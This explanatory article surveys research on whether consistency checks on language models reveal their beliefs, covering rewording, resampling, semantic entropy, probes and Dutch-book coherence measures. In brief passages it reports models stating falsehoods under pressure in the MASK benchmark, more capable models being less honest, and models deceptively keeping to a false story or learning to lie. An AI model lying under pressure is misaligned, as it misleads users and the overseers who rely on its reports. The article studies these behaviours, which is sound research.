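# Consistency checks as evidence of what a language model believes

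## What counts as a belief in a language model, and why would consistency be evidence of one?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to predict how a passage will continue by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use that ability to answer questions. Researchers often want to know what a model believes as well as what it answers, for instance to tell an honest mistake from a lie or to predict what the model will do next. Because nobody can observe a belief directly, they use consistency checks, which test whether a model's answers, internal representations or self-reports agree where they should if they came from one belief.

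Researchers can reword a question and see whether the answer changes, or ask related questions and see whether the answers fit together. They can also look for agreement in a model's internal states, as in contrast-consistent search, or ask a model to predict its own response and compare the prediction with the actual response, a method called self-prediction. Much of the appeal of these checks is that researchers can test for agreement without knowing the correct answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether it is odd or even, but it must be one or the other, and a model's answers should be consistent with that.

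### How a model produces an answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these through many layers of computation to produce a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program then picks a token, a step called sampling, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers on different runs. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of the field, warn that a high temperature may exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes the model output tokens that it normally wouldn't.

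A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Researchers often study activations with a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from them. They might run thousands of true and false statements through the model, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe receives only the activations, not the statements. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person accepts a claim.

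### Saying, encoding, believing and being right

What a language model says, what it encodes, what it believes and what is true can all differ. In human speech, too, what someone says can differ from what they believe. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that to assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. Someone reading the same sentence aloud from a worksheet doesn't vouch for anything. A language model's output may be closer to assertion or to reading aloud, and the words alone don't settle which.

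Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, based a test of honesty on this gap. They pressure a model to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement, and separately ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answer stays the same throughout, it counts as the model's belief; otherwise they record "no belief". They measure honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60).

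A model may also encode information that its output doesn't state. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of three models, scores computed from internal states ranked answers more accurately than any score computed from outputs, by an average relative gap of 40%. In this literature, knowledge usually means correct information encoded in a model, whether or not its output states it.

A system can carry information without believing it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues observe in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a dictionary carries information about the world and that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife. Neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that a system must also use the information. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes a network that learned to play the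 board game Othello. A probe could read from its activations which squares held black tiles, which shows that the network carried that information. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network made moves that suited a white tile, which shows that it relied on the information.

### Rival accounts of belief

One family of views defines belief as having the right dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing P means being inclined to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Under interpretationism, a closely related view, a system has a belief to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Neither view requires the system to have any particular internal mechanism.

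Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide the best evidence so far that models can meet this standard. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they collected 16 responses, of which three were estimates of probability and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16. For a yes-or-no decision j their equation is

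logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). A higher z always makes "yes" likelier, and each decision has its own threshold. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability estimates and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weak models did much worse, and their thresholds moved with the wording: they often needed more confidence to act when the same choice came as a bet.

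Even so, it is not obvious whose belief z would be. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the probability estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Some beliefs seem to belong to a particular conversation more than to the model as a whole.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept the interpretationist view but find it hard to apply. An observer who knows what an animal wants can infer its beliefs from its behavior, but nobody is sure what, if anything, a language model wants. Models also take descriptions of a situation as cues to play a role. And in a plain conversation, a model's only actions are utterances, so an observer can't compare what it says with anything else it does.

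Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's internal representations rather than its behaviour. They considered behaviour weak evidence because an experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts but can't pay a model. They propose four standards that a representation should meet, each to some degree, before it counts as belief-like. Accuracy requires that the answers a probe decodes from the representation be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence requires that these answers stay the same when a statement is reworded and be logically consistent, so that if "Paris is in France" is marked true, its negation is marked false. Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the representation in producing its output. They acknowledge some weak evidence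 against uniformity from a study in which the direction in activation space that separated true from false differed between positive and negated statements about cities. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that Herrmann and Levinstein were too pessimistic about behavioural evidence, at least for today's more capable models.

Others doubt that language models can have beliefs at all. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text.

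Hofweber and colleagues raise a subtler doubt. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant. The internal states of a model that has only learned to continue text are defective when they predict the text badly, whether or not they are true, so on this argument they are not beliefs. Developers usually train a model further, however, on human ratings that reward truthful answers among other things, and Hofweber and colleagues allow that this may give its states truth as a standard. For such models they measure strength of belief by comparing the probability of assenting answers with that of dissenting ones:

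credence in p = Pr(assent) / (Pr(assent) + Pr(dissent)).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions. Its credence is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This is called revealed belief, and it fails as a measure of belief for a model that has learned to lie.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses the further objection that believers must be able to change their minds on strong evidence, while a model's weights stop changing when training ends. But the model's activations still respond to the prompt, so the objection counts at most against standing beliefs in the weights. Chalmers would avoid much of the dispute, since even a thermostat represents the temperature, and one can define belief-like states that explain behaviour without requiring a mind.

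To judge consistency checks, it is enough to define a belief as a state that carries information about how things are and guides a model's answers and choices across contexts. This definition doesn't require consciousness, but it does require more than a series of matching answers, because some state must carry the information and guide what the model does.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence of a belief only so far as it is likelier with the belief than without it. Let B be the hypothesis that a model believes p, and A the observation that its answers agree on p. Bayes' rule gives

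odds of B after seeing A = odds of B before × Pr(A | B) / Pr(A | not B).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that B starts at a probability of 0.5, that a model with the belief would pass the check 90% of the time, and that a model without it would pass 60% of the time, perhaps because the question has a stock answer. The ratio is then 1.5, and a pass raises the probability of B only to 0.60. If a model without the belief would pass only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9, and a pass with exactly the same answers raises the probability to 0.90.

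Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, show how easily a consistency check can provide only weak evidence of belief. They gave a model false facts, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F), either through a persuasive prompt or by further training on invented documents. Both versions of the model used most of the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven, so these tasks hardly distinguish the two. When challenged directly, however, the prompted model often dropped the false fact, while the retrained one mostly kept it unless it was blatantly absurd. A researcher who checked only for agreement across tasks would have credited the prompted model with beliefs that it often dropped when challenged.

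We can multiply the ratios of several weak checks only if the checks are independent, meaning that, once we fix whether the model has the belief, passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. Five independent checks with a ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 7.6, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88. But if a single cause, such as the stock answer, decides all five results, the last four add nothing to the first, and the probability rises only to 0.60.

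Smolin and Wilder's method has the same issue. Their equations treat the 16 responses as independent once the hidden number z is fixed, so z captures anything that makes the responses vary together. A version with two hidden numbers predicted no better, which is some evidence for a single common cause in their tasks. That cause need not be a belief, and they grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

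Contradiction and agreement also differ in strength as evidence. If a model answers "yes" both to "Is Lyon larger than Marseille?" and to "Is Marseille larger than Lyon?", at least one answer must be wrong, whatever the cities' sizes. If it answers "yes" and then "no", the answers are consistent, but both are wrong. Something similar holds for belief. In the weaker of the two examples above, a failed check would lower the probability of belief from 0.5 to 0.20, a larger change than a pass would produce. But a contradiction does not show which answer, if either, the model believes. Chalmers suggests that a stable wrong answer points to a false belief, while an answer that changes with the prompt points to different judgements at different times.

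Psychologists and statisticians would call this a problem of reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same reading each time, and valid if it measures the right thing. A bathroom scale can be reliable and still be a poor way to measure height, even though taller people tend to weigh more. Consistency checks mostly establish reliability. Zheng and colleagues found, for instance, that models reject "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" under many rewordings. Further tests and the models' written reasoning indicated that they were applying a remembered rule about such sentences rather than reasoning about what the speaker believes, which their consistency might have suggested.

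A model's answers or internal states can agree on p for at least four reasons other than a belief in p. The check may have picked up a salient feature other than truth, such as whether most people accept a claim, that matches truth on the test questions. The answers may express the consistent views of a character that the model is simulating. The same error may recur across prompts, or across models that learned from similar text, so that repeated questions only repeat the mistake. Finally, the model may be deceptively keeping to a false story, or developers may have rewarded it for giving matching answers.

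## Does giving the same answer to reworded questions show a stable belief?

The simplest consistency checks use only a model's answers. A researcher can reword a question without changing its meaning, or repeat it word for word. Novikova and colleagues call the first approach input-based sampling and the second output-based sampling. A model that answers from a stable belief should mostly give the same answer either way. Researchers call this property paraphrase invariance when the question is reworded.

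### Rewording a question

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) established the usual form of the rewording check and introduced a test set called ParaRel. ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and the network that first showed it. To test a fact, a researcher puts its subject into every pattern for the relation, producing sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". The model fills each blank from a list of possible answers, in this case network names. The researcher then compares the answers two at a time and reports the share of pairs that match.

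With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If three of four wordings yield "Showtime" and the other yields "HBO", three of the six pairs match, so the score is 50%. Matching answers count even if they are wrong. Elazar and colleagues excluded relations with several right answers from this score. For example, Albania borders both Greece and Kosovo, so a model that names one and then the other hasn't contradicted itself.

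They tested BERT and similar models, which were small by today's standards and filled in missing words rather than held conversations. The best of them gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs. It was more consistent on facts that it got right under at least one wording (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%), so consistency was somewhat correlated with knowledge. But a program that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and only 23.1% accurate. BERT also wrongly answered "Microsoft" to all three wordings of a question about who made Yahoo! Messenger.

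### Asking the same question again

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known check based on repeated sampling in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They wanted to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. When given the same prompt asking for the target of the drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different variant.

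Simply counting different strings of words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sample several answers, ten in their main experiments, and group them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. The last step is to compute the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, over the groups:

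SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x).

Here x is the prompt, the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. Where a model's developer doesn't reveal its probabilities, the share of samples in each group serves as an estimate. If all ten samples mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. If six samples give one answer and four give another, it is

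−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67.

An even split between two answers would give 0.69, so by this measure a 6/4 split is almost complete indecision between the two. Ten different answers would give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy over the exact words scored 0.691. The method can't catch an error that a model repeats every time. It also depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the algorithm put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

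### How stable recent models are

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, applied the rewording check on a much larger scale. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), had GPT-4o mini reword each one five times, and gave all six versions to 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed between versions for 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Each added wording raised the number of distinct answers, partly because a new wording can add a distinct answer but can't remove one. Agreement across two wordings is therefore a much easier test to pass than agreement across six.

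Free-form answers show a similar pattern. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions on facts and mathematics. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, so that random sampling couldn't explain any change. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five percentage points, but the average hides changes that cancel out. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time with the original wording and 37.4% of the time across all wordings. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, its result switched between right, wrong and not attempted. The highest rate of switching was 47.5%, for a small model on mathematics problems. Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning first were more stable, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the switching.

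A model's accuracy can stay the same when questions are reworded because the model is guessing. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven older models to classify causal claims in medical abstracts. Accuracy on the original and reworded sentences never differed by more than 1.3 points, but most of the models scored about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give.

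Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions that a model got right under at least one wording with the share it got right under all of them. They treated the first share as a measure of the model's latent knowledge, and in some cases it exceeded ordinary accuracy by 30 percentage points. This measure is probably an overestimate, because more wordings give the model more chances to guess right. A model with an independent one-in-five chance of guessing right on each attempt would have a 74% chance of being right at least once in six attempts. Luck matters less for open questions about names and dates than for questions with a few obvious candidate answers.

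Another way to test stability is to leave the question alone and change what surrounds it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of each question. Before "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?", for example, they added "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." They sampled 30 answers with and without such additions and measured how far the distribution of answers moved. Their score, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

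C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original prompt, answers with added sentences),

where D is a distance between the two distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They then compared C3 with three other ways of predicting whether an answer is correct: resampling the same prompt, rewording it, and asking the model how confident it is. The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Added context (C3) | Resampling | Rewording | Self-report |
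|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

The methods ranked in the same order on all six benchmarks. Asking a model for its confidence was close to useless, and all three consistency checks did better, though only slightly on the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that rewording did worse than resampling because the models that write the rewordings sometimes change the question.

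These figures measure how well each check predicts correctness, not belief. If a model firmly believes something false, a good test of belief should show that its answers are stable, but this table counts that result as a failure. C3 also measures how much the answers change when a sentence is added, not how much they vary to begin with. Under C3's definition, a model whose answers split 6/4 both with and without the added sentence would get a perfect score, although its semantic entropy would indicate that it is very uncertain.

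### What disagreement can mean

A changed answer is evidence against a stable belief only if the reworded question kept the same meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as pieces of language with the same meaning but possibly different words and structures, and notes that punctuation or shared context can be enough to change the meaning. Elazar and colleagues used a looser standard, which they call quasi-paraphrase. Their dataset, ParaRel, pairs "was born in" with "is native to", for instance, although a person can be born in one place and be native to another in the sense of having grown up there. Graduate students asked to judge a sample of the pairs accepted 95.5% of them.

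That is high for one pair, but the errors add up over a set. If each rewording independently has a one in twenty chance of changing the question, a set of five contains at least one changed question 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Not every change alters the right answer, so the share of sets affected should be smaller, but it is still uncomfortably close to the 15 to 30% of questions on which Lunardi and colleagues found disagreement, and they had not yet checked their rewordings by hand. They were reassured that the number of distinct answers rose in an orderly way as they added wordings, but that number can never fall as wordings are added, however bad the rewordings are.

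Faghih and colleagues screened their rewordings more carefully. They used one model to judge whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original, and another to check that the two versions implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. Answers to the two versions still often differed after this filtering, so bad rewordings probably explain some of the differences but not most.

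*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how models make protective decisions, used an even stricter filter. Two models independently judged each of 285 rewritten prompts on four criteria, including whether the rewrite preserved the task's meaning and constraints, and the study dropped any prompt that either model rejected. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in behaviour on the remaining 262 prompts. This is encouraging, but the study compared overall rates, which can stay the same even when individual answers change.

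*Apples to Apples?* (August 2026) raises what sounds like a more basic objection to rewording. The paper discusses how to compare language models across languages using the probability that a model gives to a text. Poelman and de Lhoneux had found that rewording the text could change which language came out ahead. *Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases, unlike close translations, often keep only the gist, so they may carry different amounts of information and ought to have different probabilities.

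This point applies to the probability of a text, not to the answer to a question. "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Which English playwright wrote the tragedy *Hamlet*?" contain different amounts of information, and a model will give them different probabilities, but the right answer to both is Shakespeare. The extra detail matters to a rewording check only if it hints at the answer or changes which answers are correct.

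Disagreement can also come from how researchers collect and score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, varied the instructions and the answer format around each question in 12 ways. When they scored the model Gemma-2 on a science benchmark by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model read the full answers and judged whether they matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. These choices also affect newer models. On a cybersecurity benchmark in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when they had it write an answer. For Qwen3.6, writing an answer raised the score from 59.2% to 85.9%.

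Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of scoring, and they make a strong case for average accuracy. However, their human annotators found that the correctness of the answer changed at least once across the 12 formats for 27% of questions. The rewording experiments show a similar pattern of stable averages and less stable individual answers. Answers to questions about opinions may be even less stable. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites several studies in which models' answers to survey questions shifted with the order and labels of the options, and warns against treating political or value scores as stable traits.

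Even if the rewording and scoring are perfect, a model's answer may change because the model was nearly undecided. Suppose it gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, and a new wording reverses the two. If the model always outputs the more likely answer, its answer changes even though the probabilities have barely changed. Sampling several answers to each wording avoids this problem, since both wordings would then show a nearly even split.

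Researchers disagree about what such a split means. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that no stable belief lies behind them. But we would also expect a 6/4 split from a model that holds a belief with a confidence of about 0.6 and answers in proportion. Experiments by Smolin and Wilder support a third possibility, that the model reasons its way to partly different beliefs in separate runs. Disagreement between samples is therefore evidence against a firm belief that the model holds in every conversation, but much weaker evidence that the model has no belief at all.

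### What agreement can mean

Agreement across wordings is fairly good evidence that the model has not merely memorised a string of words. Researchers also use rewording solely to test for memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes asking six models 100 benchmark questions in the original wording, reworded, and in an indirect form, on the reasoning that accuracy should drop if a model relies on having seen the text before.

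A memorised association is harder to exclude, because rewordings usually keep the name of the subject. If a model has learned only to associate "Homeland" with "Showtime", it can complete every ParaRel pattern about the series without representing which network broadcast it. Similarly, something about Yahoo! Messenger evidently led BERT to answer "Microsoft" however the rest of the sentence was worded. Telling an association from a belief requires other questions, with different answers that depend on the same fact.

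A model could also answer reworded questions consistently because it has learned a general rule about a type of sentence. When Zheng and colleagues reworded sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", or inserted text between the two halves, models accepted the altered sentences no more often than the originals. This is evidence against the models having memorized the exact sentences, but a model that had learned to reject any sentence of this form would pass the same test without understanding belief.

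A model can also give consistent answers without processing the question at all. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as one would expect if each picked the same option number every time. Among larger models, the correlation was +0.79. Consistency is therefore better evidence of a stable belief in a capable model than in a weak one, because a capable model is less likely to be consistent just from repeating an option number.

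Where agreement does reflect a belief, it still doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate what a belief predicts from its weight, meaning the number of observations it is worth. If an ideal observer estimates the probability of heads at p, and that estimate is worth w earlier tosses, then after n new tosses with k heads the estimate should become

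(w · p + k) / (w + n).

Suppose that two observers both estimate a coin's probability of heads at 0.75, but one gives that estimate the weight of 9 flips and the other the weight of 151. Both give the same answer however the question is worded. After 16 tails in a row, though, the first observer's estimate drops to 0.27 and the second's only to 0.68.

Li and colleagues found differences of this size in nine models. When they summarized 64 observations, the models behaved as though they had received between 9 and 151, depending on the model. When they listed the observations one by one, the range was 20 to 53. So a model could start from the same estimate and still react differently to new evidence, depending on whether it had received the earlier evidence as a summary or a list. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

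It may be possible to measure how firmly a model holds a belief separately from the probability it assigns to that belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares beliefs to which a model assigns similar probabilities. In 83.3% of combinations of model and subject, beliefs with lower stability scores changed more when a user repeatedly challenged them. Beliefs about the locations of cities were the most stable, and those about the uses of medicines and the meanings of words were less stable.

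Long conversations can move answers much further. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. The models' tool choices in practical tasks moved in line with their stated beliefs, so this looks more like a change of belief than noise. Rewording questions in a fresh conversation would not test for this kind of shift.

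## Do a model's answers to related questions fit together and match its choices?

A model can pass a rewording check by associating a name with an answer, as BERT apparently did with Yahoo! Messenger and Microsoft. A check is harder to pass when it uses different questions whose answers constrain one another. If a model gives a claim a 70% probability, it should give the negation 30% and anything the claim implies at least 70%. If the 70% is a belief, it should also affect what the model chooses to do.

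### Finding mistakes without knowing the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such constraints to find mistakes in models that outperform people, when nobody can tell whether a particular answer is right. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. In general, each constraint specifies how the true answers to related questions must fit together. If a model's answers violate the constraint, at least one of them is wrong.

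"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position can't change who should win. Yet in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and in 0.09% it changed by more than 0.5. The paper also reports that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that sports records would get worse over time, and that GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail if they had committed more crimes.

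The chess result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a lack of belief from a contradiction. Leela's evaluations carry a lot of information about who is winning and guide its moves, but they still occasionally contradict one another.

### Why 0.7 and 0.5 are incoherent

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "It will rain in Lyon tomorrow" and 0.5 to "It will not rain in Lyon tomorrow". Exactly one of these will be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

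Betting on probabilities that don't fit together can guarantee a loss. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of a dry day. By those probabilities, a fair price is €0.70 for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains and €0.50 for a ticket that pays €1 if it stays dry. Someone who buys both at those prices spends €1.20 and gets back €1 whatever the weather, losing €0.20. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, someone who sold both tickets would be certain to lose money instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that one probability distribution could produce all of them, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

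Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this theorem into a measure. They compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against a model's probabilities for each unit staked:

profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ · (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In the rain example, the bettor does best by staking half a unit against each claim. If it rains, the bettor makes −0.5 × (1 − 0.7) − 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.10, and if it stays dry the profit is also 0.10. This profit equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, which is lowering each by 0.10, to 0.6 and 0.4.

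Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked 14 logically related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

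A model's answers can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. They also describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect beliefs. Measured coherence depends heavily on the prompt. Adding a news headline about the company made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities much less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

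It also matters whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) elicit probabilities for related events both within one conversation and across separate ones, and treat coherence within one conversation as the weaker hypothesis. A model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 for rain can subtract it from 1 to get the probability of no rain, without using any belief about the weather. Agreement across separate conversations is better evidence of belief, because the model can't see its earlier answers.

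### Claims and their complements

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested whether language models report consistent probabilities for a claim and its complement, which is true exactly when the claim is false. They used simulations of how opinions spread. In each round, an agent run by a language model receives a claim, its own earlier probability for the claim and its neighbours' probabilities, and then reports a new probability. Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its complement and every probability p with 1 − p. This leaves the information unchanged, so the reports from the original and changed versions should add up to 1. On 2,304 states taken from a running simulation, the two reports from Qwen3-4B, a small model, added up to 1.18 on average.

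They then compared this failure with sensitivity to rewording, using 24 miniature worlds that each had exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. They tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, with and without evidence about the outcome. In all six cases, the complement discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a rewording with the same meaning. Someone who had only reworded the claims would have thought these models much more stable than they are. The comparison is rough, though, because switching to the complement changes every number in the prompt and rewording changes none.

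A tendency to agree with whatever claim the models see can't fully explain these results. It would raise both reports and leave rewordings unaffected, which fits the total of 1.18, but the average total fell to about 0.89 when Imel and Qi put the original source text back into Qwen's prompt. Trouble with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation either, because "the token is red" and "the token is blue" contain no negation. Using an explicit negation instead increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma. Even so, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up to exactly 1 with evidence in view. All three models are very small by current standards, so these figures may not carry over to the strongest ones.

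We can make a model's probabilities consistent without learning anything about what it believes. If a model gives 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its complement, we can average 0.7 with 1 − 0.5 to get 0.6 for the claim, and use 0.4 for the complement. The adjusted probabilities will add up to 1 whatever the original answers were. A model that gives 0.5 for every claim would also pass a check that the two probabilities add up to 1.

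Developers can also train for coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) trained models against an adversary that made Dutch books, which reduced the profit available from negated claims about a hundredfold. In the first version, half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration, so that events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, solved this for a small model. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent but was still almost certain of its answers to most questions, and a model can be both coherent and certain while knowing very little.

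### Strength of belief and response to new information

Beliefs should also fit together over time. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 today but will give it 0.5 tomorrow morning, whatever the forecast is. We can sell it a ticket that pays €1 if it rains for €0.60 today and buy the ticket back for €0.50 tomorrow, for a guaranteed profit of €0.10. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) explains that such a guaranteed profit, called a Dutch book, is possible whenever the value a predictor now puts on a payoff differs from the value it expects to put on it after updating. The difference doesn't establish that either valuation is inaccurate.

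Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that older models updated unevenly. On science questions, supporting evidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.94. Conflicting evidence lowered it only to 0.83, although accuracy fell from 67% to 57%. These averages are hard to interpret because they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If a model switches from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts" and reports 0.8 both times, its average confidence stays the same even though it has changed its mind.

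Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, while modern reasoning models calculated the updated probabilities exactly in problems with an exact solution. Because the researchers supplied the starting probabilities, this result shows that the models can apply Bayes' rule, but not necessarily that they use it to revise their own beliefs.

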